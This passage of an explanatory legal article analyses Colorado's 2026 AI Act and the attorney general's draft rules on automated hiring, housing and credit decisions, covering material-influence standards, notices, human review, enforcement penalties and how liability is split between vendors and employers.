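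Crenshaw reports that the October draft adopts Standard 2, a choice he welcomed. He also reports that consistently applied hard cut-offs can now rebut the presumption, as can independent review and other evidence recorded at the time, so the draft seems to meet the lenders' objection too. The choice is not yet final. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups pressed for further changes at the October 26 hearing, and the attorney general's notice allowed for revisions after that date. The legislature required him to adopt rules on disclosures and consumer rights by January 1, but a rule on material influence is optional.

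### One hiring tool used five ways

The choice of standard will determine whether the law covers some of the most common recruiting tools, according to *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, a note to employers from the law firm Fisher Phillips. The résumé ranker from the earlier examples shows the difference. The results below apply the August wording of each standard to an applicant who doesn't get the job.

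| How the employer uses the tool | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| It rejects applicants automatically | Covered | Covered |
| It ranks everyone, and the recruiter reads only the top ten | Covered | Covered |
| The recruiter reads every file, then sees the score and decides | Probably covered if the decision matches the score | Probably not covered if the review was thorough and supports the decision |
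| The recruiter decides before seeing the score | Not covered | Not covered |
| It only summarizes résumés | Not covered | Not covered |

When the software rejects applicants automatically, its output is the decision, and no human judgment is weighed against it. The employer's best defense would be that the software merely applied a fixed rule. Suppose the employer had written down the rule against long employment gaps from the earlier example, and the ranker enforced it. The rule would be documented and consistently applied, like a grade cut-off. But Standard 1 refers to "other" dispositive factors, meaning factors other than the output, and here the output is just the result of applying the rule. Crenshaw wants the attorney general to confirm that tools applying preset human criteria are never covered ADMT. That would be a large concession, because it would put even the gap rule outside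 the Act.

Suppose software ranks 400 applicants and the recruiter reads only the top ten résumés. For the other 390, the ranking narrowed her options and screened what she saw, which fits both the statute and the presumption. The nine who make the top ten but aren't hired have a weaker case. The software favored them, so their rejection is hard to call consistent with its output, and under Standard 2 the recruiter's own reading probably mattered much more.

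The two standards differ when a recruiter reads an applicant's file before seeing the score. If the score is low and she rejects the applicant, the presumption applies under both standards. Under Standard 1 she has trouble rebutting it, because she saw the score before deciding and recorded no earlier judgment. Under Standard 2 she can rely on her knowledge of the job, her authority to decide and the contents of the file. But a recruiter who spent 20 seconds on each résumé would struggle to show a substantial review. If the score changed her mind, the tool should count under either standard.

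A recruiter who records her decision before opening the score has not used the score to make it. The presumption doesn't arise, because she didn't review the output before or during the decision, and Standard 1 lists a prior recorded judgment as evidence against influence. But the decision has to be final. If she changes some rejections after seeing the scores, she is deciding with the tool's help.

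The Act excludes a tool that organizes information for human review without adding its own inferences. Both standards define "other inference" broadly, to include any opinion, characterization or non-objective conclusion. For example, "worked at three firms in four years" is a summary, but "shows little loyalty to employers" is an inference, and a tool that produces it may be covered if it affects the decision. A summary can also do harm by leaving out a qualification, which the Act doesn't seem to address. The 2026 Act is narrower here than the 2024 Act, which would probably have covered a summarizer that a recruiter relied on.

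It is harder to tell whether the Act covers another common arrangement, in which software merely picks out some cases for a person to review. SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, argues that such software does not materially influence a decision. That argument is persuasive if the software only routes files, but weaker if the reviewer receives the file with a warning attached, because the warning classifies the applicant.

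### Does agreement show influence?

The Chamber mainly objects that the presumption confuses agreement with causation. It applies even when a trained reviewer reaches the same conclusion as the software on independent grounds. Crenshaw adds that the presumption penalizes accuracy, because a good tool will agree with a good reviewer more often than a bad tool will. He also thinks it reduces the incentive to have people review decisions.

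The statistical point is right. When most applicants are rejected, a rejection that matches a low score is very weak evidence that the score mattered. Suppose a recruiter rejects 90 percent of applicants and a tool independently gives low scores to 90 percent. The decisions and scores will still match for about 82 percent of applicants, because 81 percent will get both a low score and a rejection, and 1 percent will get neither.

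But the presumption applies only if the decision-maker agreed with the tool's output and had also looked at it, or worked from material the tool had screened, before the decision was final. The presumption requires the employer to produce evidence, which only the employer has, but it is not a finding. Employers can avoid it by having recruiters record their decisions before opening the scores, which takes little effort and would probably improve the review. The objection about incentives is therefore the weakest of the three, particularly against a draft that lets employers rebut the presumption by showing independent review.

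Crenshaw would drop the agreement trigger and rely on whether the reviewer understood the subject, looked at relevant information independently, and had the power to approve, modify or reject the result. The first and third tests cover only what the reviewer was able to do, so a manager who understands the subject and can overrule the software meets both, even if they click "approve" 300 times in an afternoon. Whether the review counted would then depend on evidence that the manager had looked at other information, and without a presumption the attorney general would have to find that evidence inside the company.

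EPIC, CFA and Fairplay had this sort of manager in mind when they wrote that a human "rubber stamp" should not exempt a decision from the law. They supported the statute's own definition of material influence and wanted the attorney general to read the Act's protections broadly. They argued for a low threshold because, without disclosures, a rejected person would have to prove both that software was involved and how it affected the decision. They added that the legislature had already cut the law back considerably to help business, so the remaining rights should reach as many people as the text allows.

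CCIA (2026), a trade group for technology companies, replies that the text already covers too much. It calls "non-de minimis" a much lower bar than California's, which requires technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. A low bar does have a drawback, since a large employer might have to send thousands of explanations about scores that made no difference.

Covering a tool that didn't matter creates unnecessary paperwork, but if a tool that did matter is left out, the applicant may never learn about it. The employer makes the first judgment about coverage, and if it wrongly decides that its ranker isn't covered, it sends no notice that might prompt anyone to object. That is a good reason to keep the presumption, even under Standard 2. In October, EPIC and its allies called the proposed rules a positive step but warned that deployers could use some of the provisions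 to evade responsibility.

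## What must companies do under the 2026 Act, and what can a rejected person demand?

The 2026 Act makes companies explain their decisions and reconsider them on request, but it no longer makes them look for discrimination in advance.

| Duty | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Risk management program | Deployers | Dropped |
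| Impact assessments and annual reviews | Deployers | Dropped |
| Public statement about the systems and their risks | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | Any AI system meant for consumers | Dropped, though a separate 2026 law covers chatbots |
| File on the tool for the deployer | Had to cover testing and bias | Kept, but shorter |
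| Direct notice to deployers of important updates | None; developers updated a public statement | Added |
| Notice before the decision | Had to describe the tool and its purpose | Kept, but a posted notice or link is enough |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Principal reasons, with no deadline | Kept in a different form, with a 30-day deadline |
| Correction of personal data | Yes | Kept |
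| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | Kept, if commercially reasonable, with a definition of "meaningful" |
| Records | Impact assessments, for three years after last use | Proof of compliance, for three years after each decision |

The legislature also left detailed consumer disclosures out of the statute, as the law firm Davis Polk (2026) notes, but the attorney general has restored many of the details through his rules. Seyfarth's client note *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) warns in the rest of its title that the rules create more work than the statutes suggest.

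The attorney general's office published the first draft of its rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, on August 11. It had promised a revised draft by September 23, according to the Colorado Attorney General's rulemaking page, but released it on October 6. Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a recruiting newsletter, that the attorney general adopted final rules on November 19, six weeks before the law takes effect. If so, xAI's 28 days to ask for an injunction end on December 17. The final rules replace both drafts, so a company can't rely on a provision from August without checking that they kept it.

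### The vendor's file

Under the statute, a developer must give each deployer:

- a general statement of the tool's intended uses and known harmful or inappropriate uses
- the categories of data that went into training it, as far as the developer knows them
- its known limitations and risks, including circumstances in which nobody should use it
- instructions for using it, monitoring it and, where relevant, carrying out human review
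- anything else the deployer reasonably needs for its own notices and disclosures

The developer must also tell deployers, within a reasonable time, about updates likely to change the tool's results or intended use. Public release notes are enough if the developer notifies each deployer of them directly. These duties apply only if the developer marketed, configured, sold or licensed the tool for consequential decisions, or did something similar.

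Unlike the 2024 Act, the 2026 Act doesn't require the vendor's file to include anything about testing. The file covers only the limitations the vendor knows about, so a vendor that has never compared its résumé ranker's results for men and women may have nothing to report. The vendor must explain how to monitor the tool, but the Act doesn't require the employer to monitor it.

The employer should still find out about a rule like the one against long employment gaps, because a human reviewer must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the tool's output. The vendor's instructions are the obvious place to get that information. The employer might have learned of the rule from the vendor's file on bias under the 2024 Act, but under the 2026 Act it may learn of it only because a rejected applicant could ask for a review.

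The August draft adds detail to each item. Developers would have to say which types of decision the tool is and isn't suitable for, and whether the training data included sensitive or biometric data. They should also explain, where appropriate, how to work out the reasoning behind a particular output. A developer could withhold trade secrets and information that other laws protect, but it would have to cite its legal authority and supply a version that met the requirement without revealing the protected information.

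The August draft also covers "midstream developers", companies that build someone else's covered ADMT into their own product. In the draft's example, a start-up that builds a hiring application on a large company's language model would have to obtain the model maker's documents "to the extent possible" and pass them on to its customers. There may be none to pass on, because a model maker that never offered its model for consequential decisions doesn't have to provide any.

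### Notice before the decision

Before using the tool, the deployer must give people a "clear and conspicuous" notice that it uses covered ADMT in decisions affecting them, with instructions for finding out more. A prominent link on a job application page is enough.

The notice gives applicants very little information. Unlike the notice under the 2024 Act, it doesn't have to describe the tool or its purpose. Applicants get more detail only after an adverse outcome, as Zweifel-Keegan points out. The 2026 Act also gives no one the right to insist on a decision made without software.

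The statute requires notices to be reasonably accessible to people with disabilities or limited English. To that end, the August draft would require companies to use plain language, follow recognized standards for accessible web pages, make the notice readable on a phone and provide it in the languages they ordinarily use with customers. A landlord that advertises apartments in Spanish would have to post the notice in Spanish too.

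### The explanation within 30 days

Within 30 days of making an adverse decision, the deployer must send the person, without being asked, a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role in it. It must also explain the person's rights and provide a simple way to request more information. That information includes the tool's name, version and developer, and the "types, categories, and sources" of personal data that went into it. The deployer must supply these details only to the extent that the developer has given it the necessary information.

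Nothing in the statute's list expressly requires reasons. A landlord could arguably comply by writing that it had declined an application and that a screening score was one of the things it considered. The August draft would stop that by requiring the principal reasons, stated specifically, and it sets out what this means for different kinds of decision:

| What the outcome was based on | What the company would disclose | Example from the August draft |
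|---|---|---|
| Any principal reason | The specific reason | Credit score and length of employment; "internal standards" is too vague |
| An inference | The inference and the data behind it | Socioeconomic status, inferred from job history and location |
| A score or profile | The score and the data behind it | 82 out of 100 for likely property damage, from rental history and credit score |
| An automatic cut-off | The factor that triggered it | A credit score of 580 |
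| Missing information | What the company would need in order to decide | Five years of employment history and all active professional licenses |

The company would also have to describe the roles that people and software played in the decision. In one of the draft's examples, an employer tells a rejected candidate that it gave an automated score the same weight as its interviewers' scores.

The attorney general's reading, that he can require companies to give reasons, seems the better one. The legislature told him to clarify the content of these disclosures, and said it wanted people to receive "meaningful and understandable information". It is also hard to describe a tool's role in rejecting someone without saying what the tool counted against them. A company could still argue that he has no such power, because the legislature removed the words "principal reasons", which were in the 2024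 Act.

A reason can be specific enough for the August draft and still be of little use. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarizes a comment that Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, made on the October draft. Thornhill's example is an employer that requires twelve months of relevant experience and has a record of only four for an applicant. Telling the applicant that the decision was based on "employment information" gives her nothing to check. If she knows both numbers, she can dispute the record or argue that the employer misapplied its criterion.

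The accountant from the earlier example, whom the ranker rejected for spending two years at home with a child, would do fairly well under the August draft. Because her employment gap led to automatic rejection, the employer would have to tell her that the gap was the reason. If the ranker had only taken points off for the gap, the employer might have given "employment history" as the reason without mentioning the gap.

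Under the August draft's most demanding provision, a company would be in violation if it couldn't accurately explain how a tool influenced a decision, or the principal reasons for that influence. This requirement goes well beyond the statute and would, in effect, stop employers, landlords and others from relying on a model whose results they can't explain. A recruiter who uses a language model to rank applicants can prompt the model to explain its ranking, but the explanation may not match what actually produced the ranking.

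The statute lets a deployer withhold trade secrets from this disclosure if it tells the person it is doing so. The August draft repeats this exemption without explaining how it interacts with the duty to give accurate reasons. A landlord could keep the screening company's formula secret and still name the eviction record that led to the rejection, so the exemption and the duty will conflict less often than vendors fear.

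### Credit, background-check and school notices

Two federal laws already make many companies send notices when they turn people down. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit or tell applicants they can ask for them. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a company that acts against someone because of a "consumer report", such as a credit file or background check, must name the firm that supplied the report and tell the person how to dispute it.

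Under the 2026 Act, a creditor can rely on its federal notice instead of sending a second letter, but that notice must also satisfy Colorado's disclosure requirements. The creditor can add a short statement to the notice that covered ADMT materially influenced the decision and explain how to learn more.

The August draft is more lenient toward companies than the statute. It would let a company use a federal notice if the company sent it within 30 days and added instructions for getting information about the tool and an explanation of the person's Colorado rights. The notice would not have to describe the tool's role or meet the draft's standard for reasons. The draft also extends this option to employers and landlords, although the statute's provision covers only creditors.

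In one of the draft's examples, an employer uses ADMT that draws on a consumer report to choose 10 of 87 applicants for interviews. It sends FCRA notices to the other 77 and owes them no separate Colorado disclosure. But an FCRA notice doesn't have to explain why the employer rejected someone, so those 77 people could receive less explanation than applicants rejected by an employer that bought no consumer report.

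The full Colorado disclosure applies where federal law requires no notice. In the draft's example, a bank's software decides to send an overdue credit card debt to collections. The bank would have to disclose what it inferred about how likely the customer is to repay, along with the location, credit score and payment history behind that inference.

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) gives parents and students access to school records. A school subject to FERPA can send Colorado's notices through the channels it already uses, but the notices must still include the required information. In the draft's example, a student who hoped for a full scholarship receives half of the tuition, $16,850 in the first year, and the school tells the student that the reasons were income, bank statements and high school grades. Schools can also use their existing procedures for amending records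 and hearing appeals, as long as families can ask for corrections and, where it applies, reconsideration.

### Seeing and correcting the data

After an adverse outcome, a person can ask for instructions on how to request their personal data and correct anything that is "factually incorrect or materially inaccurate". The correction right extends to job applicants and employees, whom the Colorado Privacy Act otherwise leaves out. It does not cover opinions, predictions, scores or protected evaluations.

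The August draft makes clear that companies must hand over the data itself, meaning every piece of personal data that went into the decision, plus the tool's final score, rank, recommendation or inference about the person. According to Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the October draft keeps this requirement and adds "profiles" to the list. It also states that people can't correct scores and predictions, a limit that was not in the August draft's correction rule.

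So a rejected tenant can see her score, but to get it raised she has to find a mistake in the data that produced it. Suppose a screening company gave her 41 out of 100 because of an eviction filing against someone else with the same name. Under the August draft, the landlord would have to correct its records, repeat the decision with the correct data if she asked, and send her the result. If the landlord got the filing from another company and had no documents to support it, her statement would be enough to establish the error.

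The landlord would have 45 days to respond to her request for the data or a correction, and would have to explain any refusal. It couldn't make her open an account or pay for a notarized statement to prove who she is. While it corrected the data, it would have to put the adverse decision on hold "where possible".

Crenshaw objects to disclosing scores because they often come from proprietary models. He argues that a person could use a score to work out how the model works and then cheat it, so he would have companies disclose only the categories of data behind the score. The risk is real for someone who can collect thousands of scores and compare them with the inputs, but a single rejected applicant has only one. Federal law already requires lenders to disclose the credit scores they use to refuse people, and credit scoring has remained profitable.

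The fraud argument is also weaker than it looks, because the Act excludes fraud prevention from its definition of a consequential decision and doesn't require disclosures that would compromise legally required anti-fraud programs. But vendors that consider their scores trade secrets do have one reason to worry, because the scores would have less protection when a rejected person asks for their own data. The Act's section on notices and explanations lets a deployer withhold trade secrets, but its section on data and correction has no matching exemption.

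### How far back must a company trace the data?

The most practical dispute is about sources of personal data. The August draft would require companies to name each one, whether it was a court, a former employer, a social media company or a data broker. If a broker had bought the information from someone else, the company would have to name the original source and everyone in between.

The October draft keeps the requirement to name sources and, as Crenshaw describes it, presumes that the company knows where its vendors and their suppliers got their data. A new duty would give a company that doesn't hold or control the relevant data 15 days to send the person a list of everyone who does. The list would have to state what categories of data each holds and how to exercise rights with each.

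Crenshaw calls this infeasible for companies with many vendors and many decisions. He also argues that the statute's phrase "types, categories, and sources" requires only categories of sources, because categories would be unnecessary if a company had to name every source. He misreads the phrase. The categories are categories of data, such as eviction records, and the source is where the data came from, such as a particular county court, so a person can want to know both.

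His objection to the presumption is much stronger. The statute limits the deployer's duty to information the developer gives it, and a small landlord cannot make a screening company reveal its suppliers. A rule presuming that the landlord knows them is hard to reconcile with that limit. Crenshaw proposes requiring a company to name only the source that supplied it directly, and extending the 15 days to 45.

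Naming the direct source would be enough if the rejected person could then get the next name from that source. If she can't, she may be unable to trace the information any further. A tenant who persuades one landlord to ignore a mistaken eviction record will face the same record at the next building if she never learns which company keeps it. The Chamber's preferred wording would allow the answer "public records", which would leave her to search the files of every court where she might have been sued.

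### What counts as meaningful human review

A person who has had an adverse outcome can also ask for human review and reconsideration, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The statute sets conditions for the reviewer, who must:

- have authority to approve, modify or override the decision
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available
- have training in how to do the review
- not default to the tool's output
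- have enough information to understand what the output is for, its limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the principal factors

Crenshaw describes the statute as requiring only a trained person with authority to override the decision. That description omits the primary-evidence requirement and the ban on defaulting to the system's output, which make it difficult to approve 300 decisions in an afternoon.

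The August draft adds requirements for the reviewer. Whenever feasible, the reviewer would have to be someone who didn't make the original decision and doesn't work under the person who did. They would need more knowledge of the subject when the consequences of a mistake were more serious, so reviewing a mortgage refusal would require more expertise than reviewing a phone plan refusal. Senior managers couldn't steer the reviewer or retaliate against them.

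The August draft also bars ADMT from assisting in the review. The statute has no such ban, and it requires the reviewer not to default to the output, which implies that the reviewer will see it. The draft's ban doesn't cover tools used solely to organize or summarize information for human review, because they aren't ADMT. But another part of the draft allows the reviewer to fix a faulty tool and repeat the decision-making process. If that process includes the tool, the second run might count as forbidden assistance.

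The reviewer's task depends on the complaint. If the tool may have malfunctioned, the review might involve correcting it and repeating the process. If the tool used the wrong factors, lacked important information or was applied to an unusual case, the reviewer would normally look at the evidence the person sent in. In both cases, the aim is a review that could change the outcome.

The statute doesn't define "commercially reasonable". The August draft lists seven factors, none of them decisive:

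- the type of review the person needs
- how much harm the decision does
- whether the company can reverse it
- how useful a look at the primary evidence would be
- the company's size and capacity
- the extra cost and technical feasibility of the review
- whether qualified reviewers are available

The company would have to prove with specific evidence that a review was unreasonable. If the decision is a "severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need", the draft presumes that review is reasonable, and the company could rebut this only by showing that review was technically or financially impossible or could not change the result.

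Reviews could take a busy employer considerable time. At the rates that legislative staff assumed for the probation tool in 2025, the 250 applicants whom the ranker dropped would lead to 25 reviews, taking about 37 hours, for a single job opening. An employer that filled 40 such jobs a year would need most of a full-time reviewer's hours. But few rejected applicants may ask for a review, especially if the employer has already hired someone else.

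Crenshaw says the rule in the October draft is still more prescriptive than the statute. He requested a year's delay and suggested, as an alternative, phasing in the duties, with human review among the first. Law360 reports that technology companies, banks and other businesses also complained at the October 26 hearing about conflicts with existing laws.

EPIC had the opposite worry, that deployers would use the rules to evade responsibility. Many phrases in the August draft would help them do so, such as "whenever feasible" for an independent reviewer and "where possible" for putting a decision on hold. Businesses can fairly complain about the speed of the rulemaking, but a delay would leave rejected people without a review in the meantime.

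### A refused lease

A housing example in the August draft shows how the rights work together. A property management company uses covered ADMT to decide whether to renew the leases of low-income tenants who don't receive housing subsidies. The tool analyzes each tenant's rent payments over the previous two years and any violations of the rental agreement. It predicts that one tenant is unlikely to pay, so the company decides not to renew her lease. When she gets her data, she sees that the tool counted violations even though investigations by the company or someone else had cleared her of them.

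The example has no dates. Suppose her lease ends on May 31, 2027, and both sides use all the time they have:

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Deadline set by |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | The company decides not to renew | |
| March 31 | Last day for the company to send its explanation | Statute |
| April 1 | She requests the data behind the decision | |
| May 16 | Last day for the company to respond | August draft |
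| May 17 | She sends proof that she was cleared and asks for human review | |
| May 27 | Last day for the company to confirm that it has her request | August draft |
| July 1 | Last day for the company to finish the review and answer | August draft |

The reviewer must first decide what kind of review could help. Here the reviewer must look at her evidence, because checking the software would not add the missing fact that she had been cleared. The draft presumes that this review is commercially reasonable because housing is a basic human need, and reading a few letters is not impossible for the company. The answer must explain what the reviewer considered and why, with reasons that address her evidence and don't just repeat how the tool works.

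On this schedule, the company could answer a month after she had to move out. The draft would require it to put the decision on hold "where possible". Delaying a move is usually possible if nobody else has signed a lease for the apartment, but the company might say that someone had. She could save about six weeks by asking for human review on April 1, when she requests the data. The company would then have to answer by May 16. She would have to make her case before seeing the data, although the explanation in March should at least have told her that violations were a reason.

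The Act does not require the company to reverse its decision. The company could accept that she was cleared but still reject her because it considers her payment history alone too risky.

The draft also considers a tenant with no violations who has always paid on time. Her data is correct, so the reviewer suspects that the tool malfunctioned and concludes that it needs an audit. The company would have a "particularly high burden" to show that an audit was unreasonable. A large landlord might be able to audit the tool, but a small one that licenses the software would depend on the vendor. If the company can't fix the tool, it has to consider her evidence afresh, without relying on the original result, which would probably be cheaper for a small landlord than the audit.

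### A refused store card

In the draft's example of a store credit card, the review process ends much sooner. A shopper applies for the card at checkout, and the store's ADMT turns her down. When she asks for human review, the reviewer checks that the tool worked properly, sees that her credit score was below the store's minimum and confirms the decision. The reviewer doesn't have to look at the underlying evidence.

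The difference is easy to defend because losing a store card does much less harm than losing a home, and the shopper hasn't said that anything in her file is wrong. If she had sent proof that a debt on her credit report belonged to someone else, the reviewer should have considered it, as in the lease example.

But the example is hard to reconcile with the statute, which defines meaningful human review as one in which the reviewer considers relevant, available primary evidence. The draft's reason is that the tool "functioned as expected", but the statute makes no exception for working tools. The store could argue instead that the credit score was the only evidence that mattered, or that a fuller review would not be commercially reasonable for such a small decision.

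That reason could defeat many other complaints. The ranker that dropped the accountant also functioned as expected, since its makers designed it to reject people with long gaps. An employer that followed the store-card example could confirm her rejection without reading her résumé. She would do better to argue that the tool considered the wrong factor, because under the draft, such a complaint would likely call for a look at her evidence. Whether she gets that review would depend on the seven factors, and an employer that had already filled the job would argue that the decision was hard to reverse.

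### Three years of records

For at least three years after each decision, deployers must keep the records needed to show that they complied. Developers must keep theirs for three years after creating them. The statute mentions version numbers, logs of changes and, for deployers, documents about changes they made to reduce problems. Because software changes often, an applicant who complains in 2029 about a rejection in 2027 needs to know which version of the ranker the company used.

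For each human review, the August draft would also require the company to record the reviewer's name, authority and training, the times of the review, and the evidence available. The record would include what information the reviewer had about the tool, whether the reviewer changed the result, and a written justification. The attorney general could use the recorded times to see if a reviewer had spent, for example, only 15 seconds on a lease.

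Employers will probably want similar records of the original decision. Staney advises that an employer trying to rebut the presumption of material influence needs evidence of what else the recruiter looked at, how much time they had and whether they had authority to disagree.

The statute does not require anyone to record the tool's rejection rates by sex or race. An employer could keep a complete file on each of the 250 people its ranker rejected without noticing that most of them were women.

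## Who enforces the law, and who is liable when a tool discriminates?

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the 2026 Act's requirements for notices, explanations and reviews, and the same was true of the duties in the 2024 Act. A person harmed by a tool's discrimination can still sue, but only under ordinary discrimination law. The 2026 Act adds that, in those lawsuits, the company that made the tool and the company that used it are each liable for their own share of the fault.

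### The attorney general's powers

Both AI laws rely on the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, the state's general law against deceptive business practices, for enforcement. Breaking either AI law counts as a deceptive practice, which lets the attorney general demand documents and sworn testimony, ask a court to order the company to stop, and seek penalties. District attorneys normally share these powers, but both AI laws reserve enforcement for the attorney general.

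ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation, the same as under the 2024 Act. The Consumer Protection Act counts a separate violation for each consumer or transaction involved. If the employer in the earlier example never sent explanations to the 250 applicants its ranker dropped, the maximum total would be 250 × $20,000, or $5 million for one job opening. The maximum penalty rises to $50,000 for a violation against someone aged 60 or over, so if 20 of the 250 were that old, the total could reach $5.6 million.

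These are maximums, and a judge would be unlikely to impose penalties close to them over missing letters. The number of violations is less clear for a vendor. If a software company sold its ranker to 30 employers without the required file, the court might count one violation per sale, for a maximum of $600,000, or one for every applicant the ranker scored.

Lawmakers provided little money for enforcement. The Colorado General Assembly gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the 2026–27 budget year, assuming the new law would require 0.4 of a full-time job. The department can also use its existing consumer protection lawyers, but they must also enforce the rest of the state's consumer law.

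### Sixty days to fix a violation

If a violation of the 2026 Act seems fixable, the attorney general must send the company a notice of violation before suing. The company then has 60 days to fix the problem, and the attorney general can sue only if it doesn't. A landlord that forgot to send explanations to ten rejected tenants could send them within the 60 days and pay no penalty.

The attorney general can skip this step if the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly, or if no cure is possible. A cure may be impossible, for example, when the human review comes after another tenant has moved in. If the attorney general finds a further violation during a case already under way, curing it within 60 days doesn't end the matter, but the court may reduce the penalty.

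The word "repeatedly" could cause trouble because an employer whose mail system fails once and drops 250 letters has made one mistake but committed 250 violations under the Consumer Protection Act. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked that the rules limit "knowing" and "repeated" violations to systemic or uncorrected noncompliance. That would protect a company that made an isolated error, though one error that affects 250 people is arguably systemic.

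The 2024 Act's affirmative defense helped only companies that looked for violations and fixed them. Under the new law's cure period, a company can wait for the attorney general to find a violation and then fix it. This is sensible enough when a company has failed to send a notice, because people get the notice sooner than they would through a lawsuit, but it gives companies little reason to check their own compliance.

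The cure period expires on January 1, 2030. Each January, starting in 2028, the attorney general must tell lawmakers how many cases the office has filed and completed, how many cure periods it has offered, and how many of those periods ended without the company fixing the violation. The reporting duty is in the same subsection as the cure period and expires with it, so there will be only two reports unless the legislature extends the duty.

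### What a rejected person can do without the attorney general

Under the Consumer Protection Act, someone harmed by a deceptive practice can usually sue for damages, which a court can triple if the company acted in bad faith. The 2026 Act doesn't allow such suits for violations of its own requirements. A tenant whose landlord ignores her request for human review can complain to the attorney general, but she can't ask a court to order the review, and the attorney general doesn't have to take up her complaint.

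She keeps any claim she had under other laws. If the landlord's website promised that a person reads every application when nobody does, she might have an ordinary deception claim. If the screening tool discriminated against her, she can use the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, which covers employment and housing, or the equivalent federal laws.

Colorado's job discrimination law covers employers of any size, while the main federal law covers only those with 15 or more employees. Before going to court, a job applicant must normally file a complaint with the Colorado Civil Rights Division, a state agency, within 300 days. The 2026 Act does not pause that period while the applicant waits for an explanation or a human review.

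Private lawsuits have become more important for claims of disparate impact because President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to give such claims the lowest possible priority. The order did not change the federal statutes, so applicants can still bring the claims themselves.

The 2026 Act should make some of these cases easier to start. A rejected applicant learns from the explanation that a tool played a part, and she can ask for the developer's name, so she knows whom else to sue. She still has to prove discrimination, and for a disparate-impact claim she will need other applicants' results, which the company doesn't have to give her before she sues.

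A company can't defend itself by showing that it complied with the 2026 Act. An employer could send every notice on time, review every complaint and still lose a discrimination case over the gap rule. A company also can't blame the software, because the Act states that using ADMT does not excuse a violation of other laws.

### Can an applicant sue the vendor?

Discrimination laws were written with employers in mind, and a software vendor doesn't hire anyone for its customers in the ordinary sense. *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, is the leading test of whether a vendor can still be liable.

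Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, not the employers, claiming that its screening tools disadvantaged applicants because of race, age and disability. Workday denies that its software discriminates and says that its customers make the hiring decisions.

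In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the disparate-impact claims go ahead. She rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because it didn't find workers for employers. But federal employment law also covers employers' agents, and she accepted that Workday could be one, since Mobley alleged that employers had handed its software the traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. Lin reasoned that a company should not escape the law by delegating to software a task that would be covered if a person did it.

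In May 2025, she allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. Workday had told the court that its customers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period, so the group could be very large. She later ruled that the group also included applicants scored by HiredScore, a screening product that Workday had bought. She did not decide in either of these early rulings whether Workday's tools had disadvantaged anyone, which Mobley would still have to prove with evidence about how the tools worked.

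The agency theory fits a ranker that automatically rejects applicants better than a tool that stores résumés, because the ranker does the employer's screening. A vendor could argue that it only applied criteria the employer chose.

Colorado's new law may make the agency argument unnecessary in a state case. It provides that "a developer or deployer may be held liable" in a discrimination action over a decision materially influenced by covered ADMT. The natural reading is that an applicant can sue the vendor directly. But the Act also provides twice that it creates no new private right of action, so a vendor could argue that the clause only divides liability that existing law already imposes. If that argument succeeded, the applicant would still have to show that the vendor was the employer's agent or had helped the employer discriminate, which Colorado law separately forbids. The wording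 seems to favor the natural reading, but the vendor's argument is serious and no court has settled the question.

### How the 2026 Act splits the damages

Once a court finds unlawful discrimination, it must decide how much of the fault lies with the developer and how much with the deployer. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for, and if the tool materially influenced the decision.

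Suppose the accountant the ranker dropped sues under Colorado law and proves the gap rule was unlawful. Her lost pay is $90,000. All the figures here, including the percentages, are invented because the Act has no formula for measuring fault.

| What happened | Vendor's share | Employer's share |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor built in the gap rule, and the employer used the ranker as sold despite complaints | 60%: $54,000 | 40%: $36,000 |
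| The vendor offered the gap rule as an option, and the employer turned it on | 30%: $27,000 | 70%: $63,000 |
| The vendor sold the ranker only for warehouse jobs, and the employer used it for accountants | 0%: $0 | 100%: $90,000 |

Fault is an awkward measure for disparate impact, which doesn't require intent to harm. A court would probably look at who chose the gap rule, who knew what it did and who could have changed it. The vendor might argue that the employer should have noticed who was missing from the shortlist, and the employer might answer that it couldn't see the rule.

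The split doesn't reduce the accountant's total claim unless existing law already allows a court to assign part of the fault to her. But if the vendor in the first row were bankrupt, she would collect only $36,000, because the Act doesn't create joint and several liability. It only preserves such liability where existing law provides it, which in Colorado is mainly where defendants deliberately pursued a common plan to do wrong.

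She is therefore better off suing both companies where she can. The Act preserves the usual court rules for adding parties to a case, so she can bring in the vendor after learning its name. If she sued only the employer, it might argue that the absent vendor was mostly at fault and that its own share was just $36,000.

The rule applies only to lawsuits under state discrimination law. In a federal job discrimination case, the employer may have to pay the whole award, because the Supreme Court held in 1981 that Title VII, the main federal law, gives employers no right to make another wrongdoer contribute. An applicant with a good federal claim might prefer to sue under federal law, particularly if the vendor is short of money.

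The rule also applies to some organizations that are exempt from the rest of the Act. The exemption for health providers and plans covers six sections, but not the one on fault. A hospital that doesn't have to explain a tool's role in a patient's care could still share liability with the tool's maker if the tool discriminated. The drafting is untidy, since the exemption removes the definitions that the fault section relies on.

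### Why some indemnity clauses are void

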